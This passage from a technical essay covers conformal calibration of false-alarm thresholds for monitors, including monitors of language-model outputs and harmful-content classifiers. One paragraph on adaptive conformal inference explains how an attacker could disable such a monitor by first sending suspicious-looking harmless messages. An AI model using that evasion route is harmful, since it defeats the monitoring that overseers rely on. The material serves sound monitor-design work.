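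With an exact binomial bound, this search again gives K = 5. The method has the advantage of also handling losses that vary in size, such as the share of a conversation that reviewers must read. Bounds that cover such losses can be looser for simple alarms. Schirmer and colleagues use one of these, the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound. With it, the company could have only three calibration scores above its threshold instead of four, so K would be 4 and the average rate 0.4%.

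The Small-Sample Beta Correction, from Zwart's *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026), converts between the two guarantees. Given a cap and a confidence level, it inverts the Beta law to find the highest attainable average rate that satisfies both. For a 1% cap with 95% confidence and 999 messages, that rate is 5/1,000, so the company could enter 0.5% as its target in ordinary conformal software and get the 1% cap. Zwart lists exchangeability as the only distributional assumption, although the derivation of the Beta law for a single threshold uses i.i.d. scores.

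The umbrella algorithm and the Beta correction therefore give the company the same threshold. The umbrella algorithm also trains the classifier, while the Beta correction takes the classifier as given and changes only the target.

All three methods cap the rate of only one threshold. Bista and colleagues' email filter has several, which separate messages to pass, review and block. To cap the rates of three thresholds with at most a 5% chance that any cap fails, the company could set δ to 5%/3 for each. An operator who wants to pick the rate after seeing the results needs a correction that covers every possible threshold at once. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* describes software that applies such corrections to the conformal p-values. In 20 randomised trials with δ = 10%, the corrections lowered the false discovery rate in the worst trials but reduced the number of anomalies detected.

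### Testing a threshold chosen in advance

Suppose the company instead buys an alarm whose threshold the vendor has already fixed, and runs it on 999 benign messages that the vendor has never seen. The number of false alarms then follows a binomial distribution whose unknown probability is the alarm's true rate. Clopper and Pearson published an exact confidence interval for this probability in 1934. Its upper limit is the largest rate at which the probability of getting the observed number of false alarms or fewer is at least δ.

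With δ = 5%, the upper limit on the true rate is 0.30% for zero false alarms among 999 messages, 0.91% for four, and 1.05% for five. The vendor's alarm therefore meets a 1% cap if the company counts at most four false alarms, which is also the number of calibration scores above the threshold when K = 5. For nine false alarms, the limit is 1.57%. This equals the 95th percentile of the true rate for the company's original threshold because both calculations use the same binomial sum.

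Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, warn against substituting one calculation for the other. ICML's 2026 programme lists the paper under Coppola and Espinosa. The paper criticizes three control-systems papers that use the high-probability conformal guarantee to certify how often a system stays safe. Staying safe is a fixed event with an unknown probability, like a false alarm from the vendor's product.

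Their counterexample has only two calibration cases. In terms of alarms, a message scores 1 if the vendor's alarm goes off and 0 if it does not, and the conformal rule uses n = 2 and K = 2. If both calibration messages score 1, the threshold is 1 and the conformal alarm can never go off. Otherwise the threshold is 0 and the conformal alarm is identical to the vendor's.

For a cap of 50%, the binomial formula guarantees that at least 25% of calibration sets will give a conformal alarm that respects the cap. Suppose that the vendor's true rate is 60%. Both calibration messages then score 1 in 36% of cases, and the guarantee holds only because the conformal alarm is off in those cases. If one calibration message scored 1 and the other 0, it would be wrong to conclude with 25% confidence that the vendor's rate is at most 50%, because at a true rate of 60% that conclusion would be false every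 time the conformal alarm was active.

Coppola and Mazo conclude that the conformal guarantee is unsuitable for estimating the probability of a fixed event, and they recommend a binomial interval. They are right about that reading of the guarantee, but in their example the conformal alarm can still be used to construct a weak confidence interval. Suppose an operator reports "at most 50%" when the alarm is active and "anything from 0 to 100%" when it is not. If the vendor's rate is at most 50%, both reports are true. If it is higher, the second report is still true and appears in more than 25% of samples. The operator's report is therefore correct in at least 25% of all possible samples, which makes it a 25% confidence interval. The Clopper-Pearson limit is more informative because, at the same confidence, it also gives 50% when one of the two messages set off the alarm but a lower figure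 when neither did.

### Language-model monitors calibrated both ways

In a July 2026 paper, Schirmer and colleagues compared the average guarantee with the cap, using monitors that read a language model's output as it appears. Their monitor receives a safety score after every step, and low scores are suspicious. They set the threshold once by conformal risk control, which bounds the average rate, and once by upper-confidence-bound risk control.

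One set of experiments used MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, and counted an output as safe if its final answer was correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. Another language model checked the answers, and the safety scores came from a model trained to judge individual steps of a proof or calculation.

The other experiments were on detecting harmful content. FineHarm contains single exchanges, and a classifier trained on that data set scored them token by token. Anthropic's Red Teaming data contains longer conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, scored these conversations.

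The comparison also included two versions of a more elaborate monitor, the e-valuator. At each step, it estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be for a bad output than for a good one. The "anytime" version takes its threshold from theory, while the "PAC" version sets it from held-out good outputs and has a high-probability guarantee.

Over 10 runs, the false-alarm rates of both single-threshold monitors were consistent with their guarantees. The capped monitor's whole interval across runs lay below the target, as did the other monitor's average. The anytime e-valuator's false-alarm rate exceeded its 5% and 10% targets on Mistral's answers. Its theory assumes a known likelihood ratio, so errors in estimating that ratio may explain the excess.

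The capped monitor caught fewer incorrect answers than the monitor with the average guarantee, as expected from its stricter threshold, and was slightly slower. Both flagged incorrect answers about halfway through on average, well before the e-valuators did, but the e-valuators caught more. The single-threshold monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs on FineHarm, but detection stayed below 80% on the Red Teaming conversations.

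The choice of safety score mattered more than the choice of guarantee. When Schirmer and colleagues used Mistral's own token probabilities as the score instead of a model that judged the steps, detection fell from over 90% to around 50% at a false-alarm target of about 30%.

Ten runs, however, provide little evidence about whether the procedure's chance of failure is at most δ. Even if all ten thresholds had kept the true false-positive rate within the cap, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on that chance would be 26% at 95% confidence. The experiment provides better evidence about the drawbacks of the cap than about how often the procedure fails, and the main support for the 1 − δ part of the guarantee is still the proof.

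### Why δ cannot be zero

Without assumptions about the scores, only a rule that never raises an alarm can reduce the failure probability to zero.

Suppose a rule keeps the true rate at or below α for every calibration set and every distribution of benign scores. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the scores in any calibration set, and suppose some possible score x lies above the threshold the rule sets from them. Consider a benign population in which a share β of messages score x, where β is slightly larger than α, and the rest score s₁, …, sₙ in equal proportions.

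The company draws exactly s₁, …, sₙ from this population with probability at least ((1 − β)/n)ⁿ, which is tiny but positive. The rule would then set the same threshold as before, and that threshold would flag at least a share β of benign messages, which breaks the cap. So no possible score can lie above the threshold. The same argument works for every calibration set, so the rule never alarms.

With 999 messages and K = 1, the true rate of the company's alarm rule exceeds 1% with probability 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 1 in 23,000. This unavoidable risk is small enough for most purposes, but the average false-positive rate would be only 0.1%.

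Extra knowledge can make an absolute cap possible. If the company had to screen only a closed archive of 10,000 benign messages, it could calibrate on 9,900 of them and raise an alarm only for scores above the highest in that set. At most, the remaining 100 messages, or 1% of the archive, could then set off the alarm.

### Failures among the certificates issued

The failure probability δ covers all the calibration sets that an operator might have drawn, including those from which the operator would have issued no certificate. Including those sets matters when a procedure can end without a certificate. It makes no difference for the rank rule with a 1% cap and at least 299 messages, because the rule then always yields a threshold.

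Suppose that 1,000 vendors each submit an alarm for testing on 999 fresh benign messages, and that an alarm receives a certificate for a 1% cap if it raises at most four false alarms. If every alarm has a true rate of 1.2%, each has a 0.74% chance of passing. About seven alarms will receive certificates, all of them false. The test's guarantee still holds, because it wrongly certified fewer than 5% of the alarms tested.

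Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, measured this effect in a different setting. They filter recordings of simulated robots so that another program can learn from the safer ones, keeping each recording whose safety score passes a threshold. Their procedure uses 200 recordings with known outcomes to test whether at most 25% of the selection is unsafe, with δ = 10%. It starts with the strictest threshold and moves to looser ones until a test fails. If the first test fails, it issues no certificate.

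They repeated the calibration 2,000 times for each task, random seed and sample size (50 to 400 labelled recordings). The probability of issuing a false certificate never exceeded 7.8%. On a task called Ant, however, every certificate issued was false. Even the strictest selection of Ant recordings was more than 25% unsafe, so a certificate could only come from an unlucky sample, which occurred in less than 1% of the draws.

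The failure rate among issued certificates has a simple upper bound:

P(cap broken, given a certificate) ≤ δ / P(certificate issued)

At δ = 10%, a procedure that certifies half the time could be wrong in up to 20% of its certificates. One that certifies less than 10% of the time has no useful bound. Haroon and Fleming therefore estimate the probability of certification from the same labelled recordings and report it with the threshold. A buyer who sees only a vendor's certificate would need to ask how many alarms, or versions of the same alarm, the vendor had tested.

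### Choosing among classifiers

A similar problem arises when one company tries several classifiers. Suppose it has ten, uses the same 999 messages to set a threshold with K = 5 for each, and deploys whichever catches the most attacks. Each threshold has a 2.9% chance of breaking the 1% cap, so the chance that at least one of the ten does could be as high as 29%. The company may also be more likely to choose a threshold that breaks the cap, because a threshold that is too low catches more attacks.

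The simplest correction divides δ by the number of candidates. Each of the ten classifiers then gets a δ of 0.5%, which lowers K to 3 and the average false-positive rate to 0.3%. With probability at least 95%, the true false-positive rates of all ten thresholds are within the cap, so the company may choose any of the classifiers. The company can avoid the correction by choosing the classifier on other data and using the 999 messages only to set the final threshold.

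Tong and colleagues suggest choosing the best of several classifiers by plotting each one's detection rate against the upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate. The limit holds for each threshold separately, so someone who picks a threshold after looking at the whole plot would need a correction.

Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, show how demanding such choices can be. They tested rules that turn the output of a medical-image classifier into an action, such as routine follow-up or urgent referral. They wanted to cap the rate of sending severe cases to a harmful action at 1%, with a 5% chance of any false claim, and they divided that 5% among all the rules and patient groups they tested.

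Li and Yu had 366 severe cases for this test on chest X-rays from COVID-19 studies. A single claim about one rule would have needed at least 299 cases with no errors. Including the claims about coverage and patient subgroups raised the minimum to 459 for one rule and 1,233 for the full family of candidate rules. They therefore issued no certificate at 1%, although one at 5% was possible.

The minimum number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of claims, so it less than tripled between one rule and the full family. A small subgroup can be a bigger obstacle. In the skin-cancer data, the chosen rule made no errors on 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, but the corrected upper limit on its error rate was 21.6%. Even without correction, the limit would have been 6.9%, because a 5% cap needs at least 59 cases.

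### Whether an average is enough

Some operators have little reason to cap the true rate. If every false alarm takes a reviewer three minutes, the expected review time depends only on the average false-positive rate, so a company that cares only about expected cost can ignore how the true rate varies around that average. At an average of 1%, 10,000 benign messages lead to an expected five hours of review. Lowering K to 5 would save two and a half of those hours, but with the normal scores from the earlier example, the alarm would catch 28% of attacks instead of 37%, a bad trade if missed attacks are costly.

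The average guarantee also suits an organisation with many independently calibrated monitors, because false-positive rates above the target on some monitors are largely offset by rates below it on others. Capping the rate of each monitor would lower detection on all of them to prevent those excesses.

A company with one monitor has no other thresholds to offset a bad one. If its calibration set yields a threshold with a true false-positive rate of 1.5%, every benign message has a 1.5% chance of raising an alarm for as long as that threshold stays in use. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* says the average guarantee offers "limited reassurance" when an operator collects a reference set once and reuses it.

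The harm from false alarms may also grow faster than their number. Reviewers who see too many begin to distrust the system, and a team with fixed hours leaves some alarms unread. Suppose the company's reviewers can cope with a true rate of up to 1.2%. With K = 10, about 24% of calibration sets would give a threshold whose true rate exceeds that limit, compared with 0.7% for K = 5. The chance of a true rate above 1.5% also falls, from about 7% to 0.08%.

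Schirmer and colleagues recommend the high-probability method when a single violation would have serious consequences and the operator has enough calibration data. The choice often depends mainly on the amount of data. With 299 messages, a 1% cap reduces the average rate to a third of its target, so an operator needs a strong reason to accept the additional missed attacks. With 9,999 messages, the average is still 0.84%, and the cap causes few additional missed attacks. The cap does not limit the number of alarms in any one week.

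## Limits on the number of false alarms in one deployment

The number of false alarms that reach a review team depends on two random samples. The calibration set affects the threshold, and the batch of 10,000 benign messages affects how many scores exceed it. The beta-binomial distribution accounts for both, and the company can use it to choose K for a given workload.

### The chance that the next message raises an alarm

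Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives the law by adding one new case at a time. Suppose m benign messages have arrived since calibration and k of them have set off the alarm. If all the messages are exchangeable and no scores tie, the next benign message is equally likely to take any of the n + m + 1 positions in the combined ranking. Knowing which earlier messages set off the alarm gives some information about the order of the earlier scores, but it does not make any position more likely for the new one.

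Above the threshold there are already K − 1 calibration scores and k scores from deployment. A new score can land above the threshold in K + k positions, so

P(the next benign message raises an alarm) = (K + k) / (n + m + 1)

For the company's first message, this probability is 10/1,000, or 1%. For the second, it is 11/1,001, or 1.10%, if the first raised an alarm, and 10/1,001, or just under 1%, if it did not. In the running example, with 131 false alarms among the first 10,000 benign messages, the probability for the next one is 141/11,000, or 1.28%.

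The same rule governs Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability. The urn starts with 10 red balls and 990 white ones. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The number of red balls in 10,000 draws has the same distribution as the number of false alarms.

Multiplying the probabilities along a sequence of messages gives a product that depends on how many alarms there were but not on their order. Multiplying again by the number of possible orders gives the beta-binomial law:

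P(k false alarms in m) = C(m, k) × n! (K + k − 1)! (n − K + m − k)! / ((K − 1)! (n − K)! (n + m)!)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages out of m. With p = K/(n + 1), the mean and variance are

mean = mp

variance = mp(1 − p) × (n + m + 1) / (n + 2)

For 10,000 benign messages, the company should expect 100 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 33. If it knew that its threshold's true false-alarm rate was exactly 1%, the standard deviation would be about 10.

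The extra variation comes from the shared threshold. As Marques points out, the outcomes are dependent even when the messages are i.i.d., because every message is compared with a threshold from the same calibration set. A false alarm is slight evidence that this threshold is too low, so another is more likely after it. The outcomes for any two messages have a correlation of about 0.001, the same as two p-values from one calibration set. But 10,000 messages form almost 50 million pairs, and together their correlations make the variance eleven times as large as it would be if the outcomes were independent.

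Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, proves that for i.i.d. data, tied scores cannot raise the chance of exceeding any given number of errors above the beta-binomial probability.

### Choosing K for a review team

Suppose the reviewers can handle 120 false alarms in the time that 10,000 benign messages take to arrive, and the company wants at least a 95% chance of staying within that limit. It can find the right K by ranking all n + m scores together. More than C new messages score above the threshold exactly when the top K + C scores include fewer than K calibration scores. Under exchangeability, the cases in those top positions are a random sample from all n + m, so

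P(more than C false alarms) = P(H ≤ K − 1)

where H is the number of calibration cases among K + C cases drawn without replacement from the n + m. H has a hypergeometric distribution, which most spreadsheets can calculate. The table applies the formula to 999 calibration messages and 10,000 benign messages in deployment.

| K | Average number of false alarms | Chance of more than 100 | More than 120 | More than 150 |
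|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 45.3% | 24.6% | 7.5% |
| 9 | 90 | 33.3% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| 8 | 80 | 22.4% | 9.5% | 2.1% |
| 7 | 70 | 13.5% | 5.01% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 60 | 7.2% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 50 | 3.3% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

For a limit of 120, K = 7 narrowly fails, so the company needs K = 6. The team will then see 60 false alarms on average, half of what it can handle. Most of that unused capacity is due to the small calibration set. If the company knew the benign score distribution exactly, it could set a threshold that would produce about 104 false alarms on average and more than 120 only 5% of the time.

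If the cap were on the true false-alarm rate instead of the count, K = 7 would meet the 5% requirement, because the chance that the true rate exceeds 1.2% is 4.5%. The limit on the count is harder to meet because a threshold with an acceptable true rate can still produce too many false alarms in one batch by chance.

This difference is much larger for short deployments. The Small-Sample Beta Correction has one version for the true rate and another for a finite window of future cases. Zwart tested the finite-window version by simulation, with a window of 100 cases, a 10% target error rate and δ = 10%. The table shows the theoretical probabilities, which closely matched the simulated frequencies over a million calibration draws.

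| Calibration cases | K | Chance that the true rate exceeds 10% | Chance of more than 10 errors in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (uncorrected) | 45.1% | 40.7% |
| 100 | 6 | 5.8% | 9.6% |
| 500 | 50 (uncorrected) | 47.8% | 41.5% |
| 500 | 34 | 0.5% | 9.6% |

With 500 calibration cases, K could be as high as 41 if the only requirement were a cap on the true rate. Limiting the errors in a window of 100 cases lowers K to 34, which leaves almost no chance of a true rate above 10%. More calibration data would not help much, because even with a perfectly known threshold, the true rate would have to be about 7.1% or lower to keep the chance of more than 10 errors in 100 cases at or below 10%.

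Zwart's written formula for the correction requires one correct case too many when the target corresponds to a whole number of cases. For 100 cases and a 10% target, it requires at least 91 correct, although 90 is enough. The published tables use the right number.

Zwart also tried the correction on Tox21, a collection of twelve laboratory tests for toxic chemicals. Calibration was separate for toxic and non-toxic compounds, and one test had only 46 toxic compounds to calibrate on. Over 100 random splits of the data, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 30.5% of cases without the correction and 6.8% with it. The correction also reduced the share of compounds that received a single definite label from 52% to 40%. The splits all reused the same compounds, so they vary less than independently collected data would.

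Overloaded weeks are concentrated in the few deployments with a bad threshold, and most deployments have hardly any. A 95% chance of staying within capacity therefore does not mean that the team will be overloaded in one week out of twenty. Suppose 10,000 benign messages arrive every week and the company uses K = 6, so the chance of exceeding 120 false alarms in the first week is 2.3%. If that week brings 125, the expected number for the second week is 119, and the chance of exceeding the limit again is close to one half.

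### Why a longer deployment does not remove the error

A high false-positive rate early in a deployment may not even out over time. Chance variation in the messages does even out, but the threshold is fixed, so its true false-positive rate does not change. The table compares the standard deviation of the realised rate for the company's original threshold, with K = 10, with that for a threshold known to have a true rate of exactly 1%.

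| Benign messages | Expected false alarms | Standard deviation of the realised rate | If the true rate were known to be 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.04 points | 0.99 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.44 points | 0.31 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.33 points | 0.10 points |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.32 points | 0.03 points |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.31 points | 0.01 points |

Beyond the first few thousand messages, the standard deviation barely changes. It approaches 0.31 points, the spread of the true rate across calibration sets.

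Marques proves in general that, as the number of future cases grows, a run's realised rate converges to its true rate, which varies between runs according to the Beta law. If the company's threshold has a true rate of 1.2%, the realised rate will settle at 1.2%, and waiting longer will not bring it back to 1%.

Only a larger calibration set narrows the range of these limits. Marques calculated that, for a target error rate of 5%, 1,806 calibration cases give a 95% chance that the limit is within one percentage point of the target, and 7,278 give the same chance that it is within half a point. By the same reasoning, the company would need roughly 9,500 messages for a 95% chance that its long-run false-positive rate is between 0.8% and 1.2%.

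### Adding new benign scores to the calibration set

A company that learns which messages were benign can keep calibrating during deployment. In what Vovk calls the on-line mode, it adds the score of each confirmed benign message to the calibration set and recalculates the threshold before the next message arrives.

This corrects a bad threshold automatically. A false alarm adds a score above the threshold. The set then has 1,000 scores and K is still 10, so the threshold moves up. Messages that raise no alarm add scores below the threshold, and after 100 new messages K rises to 11, which moves the threshold down. One false alarm per 100 benign messages leaves the threshold where it was.

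*Hedging predictions in machine learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2007) states that if the method breaks ties at random, errors are independent and each occurs with probability exactly α. The number of false alarms in 10,000 benign messages then follows a binomial distribution, with a standard deviation of about 10 instead of 33. The chance of more than 150 false alarms falls from 7.5% to about one in a million.

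The alarms are independent even though every threshold depends on the earlier messages. A new message's rank among all the scores so far is independent of the order in which the earlier ones arrived. It is therefore also independent of how each earlier message ranked when it was new, which determined whether that message raised an alarm. This argument does not apply to a fixed threshold, because every new message is then compared with the same 999 scores.

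Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the errors are also independent without random tie-breaking, provided the scores are distinct. The alarm probability is then slightly below 1% whenever 0.01(n + 1) is not a whole number. Their proof also requires a scoring rule that does not depend on the order of the earlier data. A fixed classifier meets this condition, but one that the company keeps retraining with more weight on recent messages would not.

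*On-line predictive linear regression* proves a stronger result, that the randomised p-values themselves are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If an operator uses several thresholds, such as one for review and one for blocking, the false alarms at each threshold are therefore independent from one message to the next.

### Adaptive conformal inference

The on-line mode still assumes that the messages are exchangeable. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop that assumption and steer the false-alarm frequency directly. Their method keeps a working target αₜ, which replaces α in the alarm rule and changes after every labelled benign message:

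αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if message t raised a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size that the operator chooses. With α = 1% and γ = 0.005, each false alarm lowers the working target by 0.495 percentage points and each benign message that raises no alarm increases it by 0.005 points, so 99 such messages offset one false alarm.

Adding up the changes over T messages gives

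αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γT(α − realised rate), with t = T

The working target cannot drift far. If it falls below 0, the alarm cannot go off, so the next benign message raises it. If it rises above 1, every message sets off the alarm, so the next benign message lowers it. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and

|realised rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

If the company starts at α₁ = 1%, the bound after 10,000 labelled benign messages is 0.995/50, or 1.99 percentage points. The bound looks almost useless for a 1% target, since it allows any rate from 0 to 2.99%.

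Nearly all of that slack is below 1%, though. The realised rate can exceed 1% only if the working target ends below its starting value, which was only one percentage point above zero. The excess is therefore at most (α₁ + γ)/(γT), which is 0.03 percentage points. An exact count of the steps gives a limit of 102 false alarms among the company's 10,000 messages. This limit involves no probability and holds for any sequence of benign messages, including one that an adversary designed to cause false alarms.

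The method enforces the limit by making the alarm less sensitive, sometimes to the point of switching it off. If the company keeps its 999 calibration scores, one false alarm lowers K from 10 to 5, and a second immediately afterwards lowers it to 0. The alarm then stays off for between 18 and 99 benign messages. Every attack that arrives in that time gets through, and an attacker could switch the alarm off this way by first sending harmless messages that look suspicious.

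A smaller step reduces these swings but weakens the limit. With γ = 0.0005, a false alarm lowers the working target by only 0.05 points, and the company could have almost 120 false alarms in 10,000. The two-sided bound becomes 19.8 points.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the adaptive guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the stream. The adaptive guarantee does not ensure that any particular message has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If attacks were rare, a monitor that ignored the scores and flagged every hundredth message would also have a false-alarm frequency close to 1%. The on-line mode gives each benign message a 1% chance of a false alarm, but only if the messages are exchangeable.

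### The labels that updating requires

Both methods require information about benign messages that raise no alarm, as well as about false alarms. The on-line mode uses the scores of these unflagged messages, and the adaptive method uses the fact that they raised no alarm. If reviewers read only flagged messages and the company added only the confirmed false alarms to the calibration set, the set would fill with high scores. The threshold would rise with every false alarm, and the monitor would catch fewer and fewer attacks.

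When attacks are rare, the company can treat every silent message as benign. Suppose the monitor misses 100 attacks while 10,000 benign messages pass through. In the adaptive method, counting those attacks as silent benign messages raises the working target by a total of 0.5 points, which allows one extra false alarm. The effect on the on-line mode is similar in size. The shortcut becomes risky if someone can flood the monitor with low-scoring attacks, because both methods would then lower the threshold and send more benign messages to review.

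*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder setting, in which the operator never learns whether the method's predictions were right. For each case, the method either makes a prediction or asks for the correct label. The paper's example is safety monitoring of language models, where a cheap monitor handles most inputs and passes some to a human or a stronger model. Over T cases, the method requests labels for an expected share of T^(−1/3), and the share it predicts correctly falls short of the chosen level by an amount of the same order.

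For 10,000 cases, that means about 464 labels, or 4.6% of the stream. Skalse and colleagues count every request for a label as an error, so the expected success rate cannot exceed 95.4%. A stream would need at least a million cases to reach a 99% success rate, which corresponds to a 1% false-alarm target. The method saves many labels, but its guarantee is too loose for the company's purpose.

### Exchangeable or i.i.d. messages

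The guarantees for fixed and updated thresholds rest on different assumptions about the benign messages.

| Guarantee | Assumption about benign messages | Labels needed during deployment |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate of at most α on average | Exchangeable | None |
| Beta-binomial law for the next m messages | Exchangeable | None |
| Beta law for a run's long-run frequency | Exchangeable, in a sequence that could continue forever | None |
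| High-probability cap on the rate in a given population | I.i.d. from that population | None |
| Independent false alarms in the on-line mode | Exchangeable | Every benign message |
| Adaptive limit on the realised frequency | None | Every benign message |

The proof of the beta-binomial law uses only the ranks of the n + m scores, so exchangeability is enough. The law holds exactly for the shuffled archive of 10,999 messages, even though those messages are not independent. But the archive has no long-run frequency of false alarms, because it is finite.

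By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn every message independently from it. Given that distribution, the messages are i.i.d., so the true rate of the threshold follows the Beta law. This law does not depend on which distribution was picked, so it also holds when the distribution is unknown. Marques uses this argument to derive the law for the long-run frequency.

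The true rate must then be the rate under the distribution that was picked. Zwart instead defines it as the probability that a new case is an error given the calibration data, and under that definition exchangeability alone is not enough for the Beta law. Suppose scores in each deployment vary around a typical level, and these levels differ enormously between deployments. An operator calibrates on a single message with K = 1, so the alarm goes off whenever a new score exceeds that message's score.

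The operator cannot tell from one calibration score whether it is high or low for this deployment. Whatever that score is, the probability of an alarm on the next benign message, given the calibration data, is therefore about one half. The Beta law, under which all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, describes the long-run frequency of false alarms rather than this probability. That frequency varies across deployments because the calibration message happens to score near the top in some and near the bottom in others.

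The difference matters when an operator wants to cap the false-alarm rate in a particular population. Suppose a vendor picks one of its 50 customers at random, calibrates an alarm on 999 of that customer's benign messages and deploys it there. Over the random choice of customer, the calibration and deployment messages are exchangeable, and the number of false alarms this customer will see follows the beta-binomial law. If the customer's messages are i.i.d., the vendor can also cap the true rate for this customer with high probability. It cannot claim the same cap for its customers as a whole, because the 999 messages are not independent draws from all of their traffic. To claim that cap, the vendor would have to sample each calibration message independently from the combined traffic of all 50.

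## What counts as one case, and when calibration stops applying

A false-positive guarantee covers only the kind of case that the operator counted during calibration. If the operator calibrates on single messages but its reviewers read whole conversations, they cannot tell from a 1% target how many benign conversations they will have to read. The guarantee also no longer applies when new benign cases stop resembling the calibration set.

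### From messages to conversations

Suppose each benign message raises an alarm with probability p, and a conversation goes to review if any of its messages raises an alarm. If the alarms are independent, a benign conversation of L messages goes to review with probability 1 − (1 − p)^L. Gao gives the figures for a 5% rate per message, and the table compares them with those for the company's 1% rate.

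| Messages in the conversation | Conversation rate at 1% per message | At 5% per message | Possible range at 5% without independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.6% | 5% to 25% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 5% to 50% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 64.2% | 5% to 100% |

Without independence, the conversation rate can be anywhere from p to Lp, capped at 100%. It equals p when every message in a conversation sets off the alarm or none does, and Lp when no conversation has more than one alarm. Messages in one conversation tend to resemble each other, so the real rate is probably below the rate under independence, but testing on more single messages cannot show by how much.

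### Calibrating on each episode's highest score

A conversation triggers an alarm at some point if and only if its highest score exceeds the threshold. The company can collect 999 benign conversations, take the highest score from each and set the threshold at the tenth largest of these. By the usual rank argument, the monitor then flags 1% of benign conversations on average, however often it checks them. Schirmer and colleagues' any-step alarm rule uses the same idea.

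The messages within a conversation may depend on each other in any way. *ENCP* (2026), a method for robots that follow written directions, also takes one score per episode. It assumes that episodes are exchangeable, but not that the steps within an episode are.

An alternative is to give each step its own threshold and divide the target among the steps. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes both methods for a monitor that checks whether an image generator is reproducing a training image. With ten steps and a 1% target, each step gets 0.1%, so the alarm cannot go off with fewer than 999 calibration episodes. A single threshold on the highest score needs only 99.

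Some monitors instead let the threshold vary over time, because scores may normally rise as a task progresses. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which monitors robots for impending failure, uses some successful episodes to estimate the normal course of the scores. It then finds the largest deviation from that course in each of the remaining successful episodes and uses a quantile of these deviations to set the height of the threshold. The calibration still uses one number per episode.

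Counting each episode as one case reduces n sharply. If the company's 999 messages came from about 100 conversations, n is 100 and K is only 1. A 1% cap at δ = 5% needs at least 299 cases, which would then mean 299 conversations, or nearly 3,000 messages. One of Gao's tests of monitors for web agents had only 23 independent benign cases for calibration. A 10% cap at δ = 5% needs at least 29, so the monitor raised no alarms.

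The operator also has to decide what counts as one case. In another test, Gao counted ten attempts at the same task as one case, to represent a system that may retry. He warns that the result does not apply to an agent that runs each task once. Length matters too, because a longer conversation has more chances to produce a high score. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, calibrated a monitor for surgical videos on 90-second windows and note that its guarantee does not extend to longer ones.

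### Correlated calibration cases

Even when the company wants a rate per message, it cannot treat 1,000 messages from 100 users as 1,000 independent cases. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) works out the extreme case in which all the scores in a cluster (here, one user's messages) are identical.

Suppose each of the 100 users contributes ten messages, all with that user's one score, and the company wants to cap the true rate at 1% for messages from new users. With 1,000 independent messages and δ = 5%, K would be 5, and the chance of exceeding the cap would be 2.9%. But the ten highest scores all belong to one user, so the fifth-highest score is the highest of 100 independent scores. The true rate therefore follows Beta(1, 100) and has a 37% chance of exceeding 1%.

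The average guarantee can fail as well. At a target of 1.1%, K is 11, and the eleventh-highest score belongs to the user with the second-highest score, so the average false-positive rate is 2/101, or 1.98%. Real messages from one user are less alike than in this example, so the effective number of cases is between the number of users and the number of messages.

Correlation also makes test results less certain than they look, as in monitoring of the ATLAS detector at the Large Hadron Collider. ATLAS records particle collisions in sessions lasting hours, divided into blocks of about a minute, and physicists reject blocks in which the equipment malfunctioned. In *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data*, Wang (2026) trained a classifier on public ATLAS data with artificial defects added, set its threshold to target a 1% false-positive rate using clean blocks from earlier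 sessions, and tested it on later sessions.

Over eight test periods, the classifier flagged 1.0% of 23,328 clean blocks. The rate was between 0.1% and 0.7% in six of the periods, and 2.3% and 3.1% in the other two. One session produced most of the false alarms in the worst period. In one version of the model, 79 of that session's 140 clean blocks were flagged, compared with 26 blocks across the period's other 29 sessions. Without that session, this version's rate for the period would have been 0.7% instead of 2.6%. It flagged all of the session's last 43 clean blocks, so conditions probably changed during the session.

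Wang therefore calculated his intervals by resampling whole sessions. He built each of 1,000 artificial test sets by drawing sessions at random with replacement, so all the blocks of a session were included or left out together. This made a large difference when he compared a classifier trained only on generic defects with a simpler search for known patterns, setting both to flag 1% of clean test blocks. The classifier caught 11 percentage points more defects, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to +14.6. The interval extended below zero only because of the same unusual session, and without that session it ran from +10.0 to +15.0. Resampling single blocks would have kept the session's share of false alarms nearly constant and hidden this uncertainty.

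### Changes that break exchangeability

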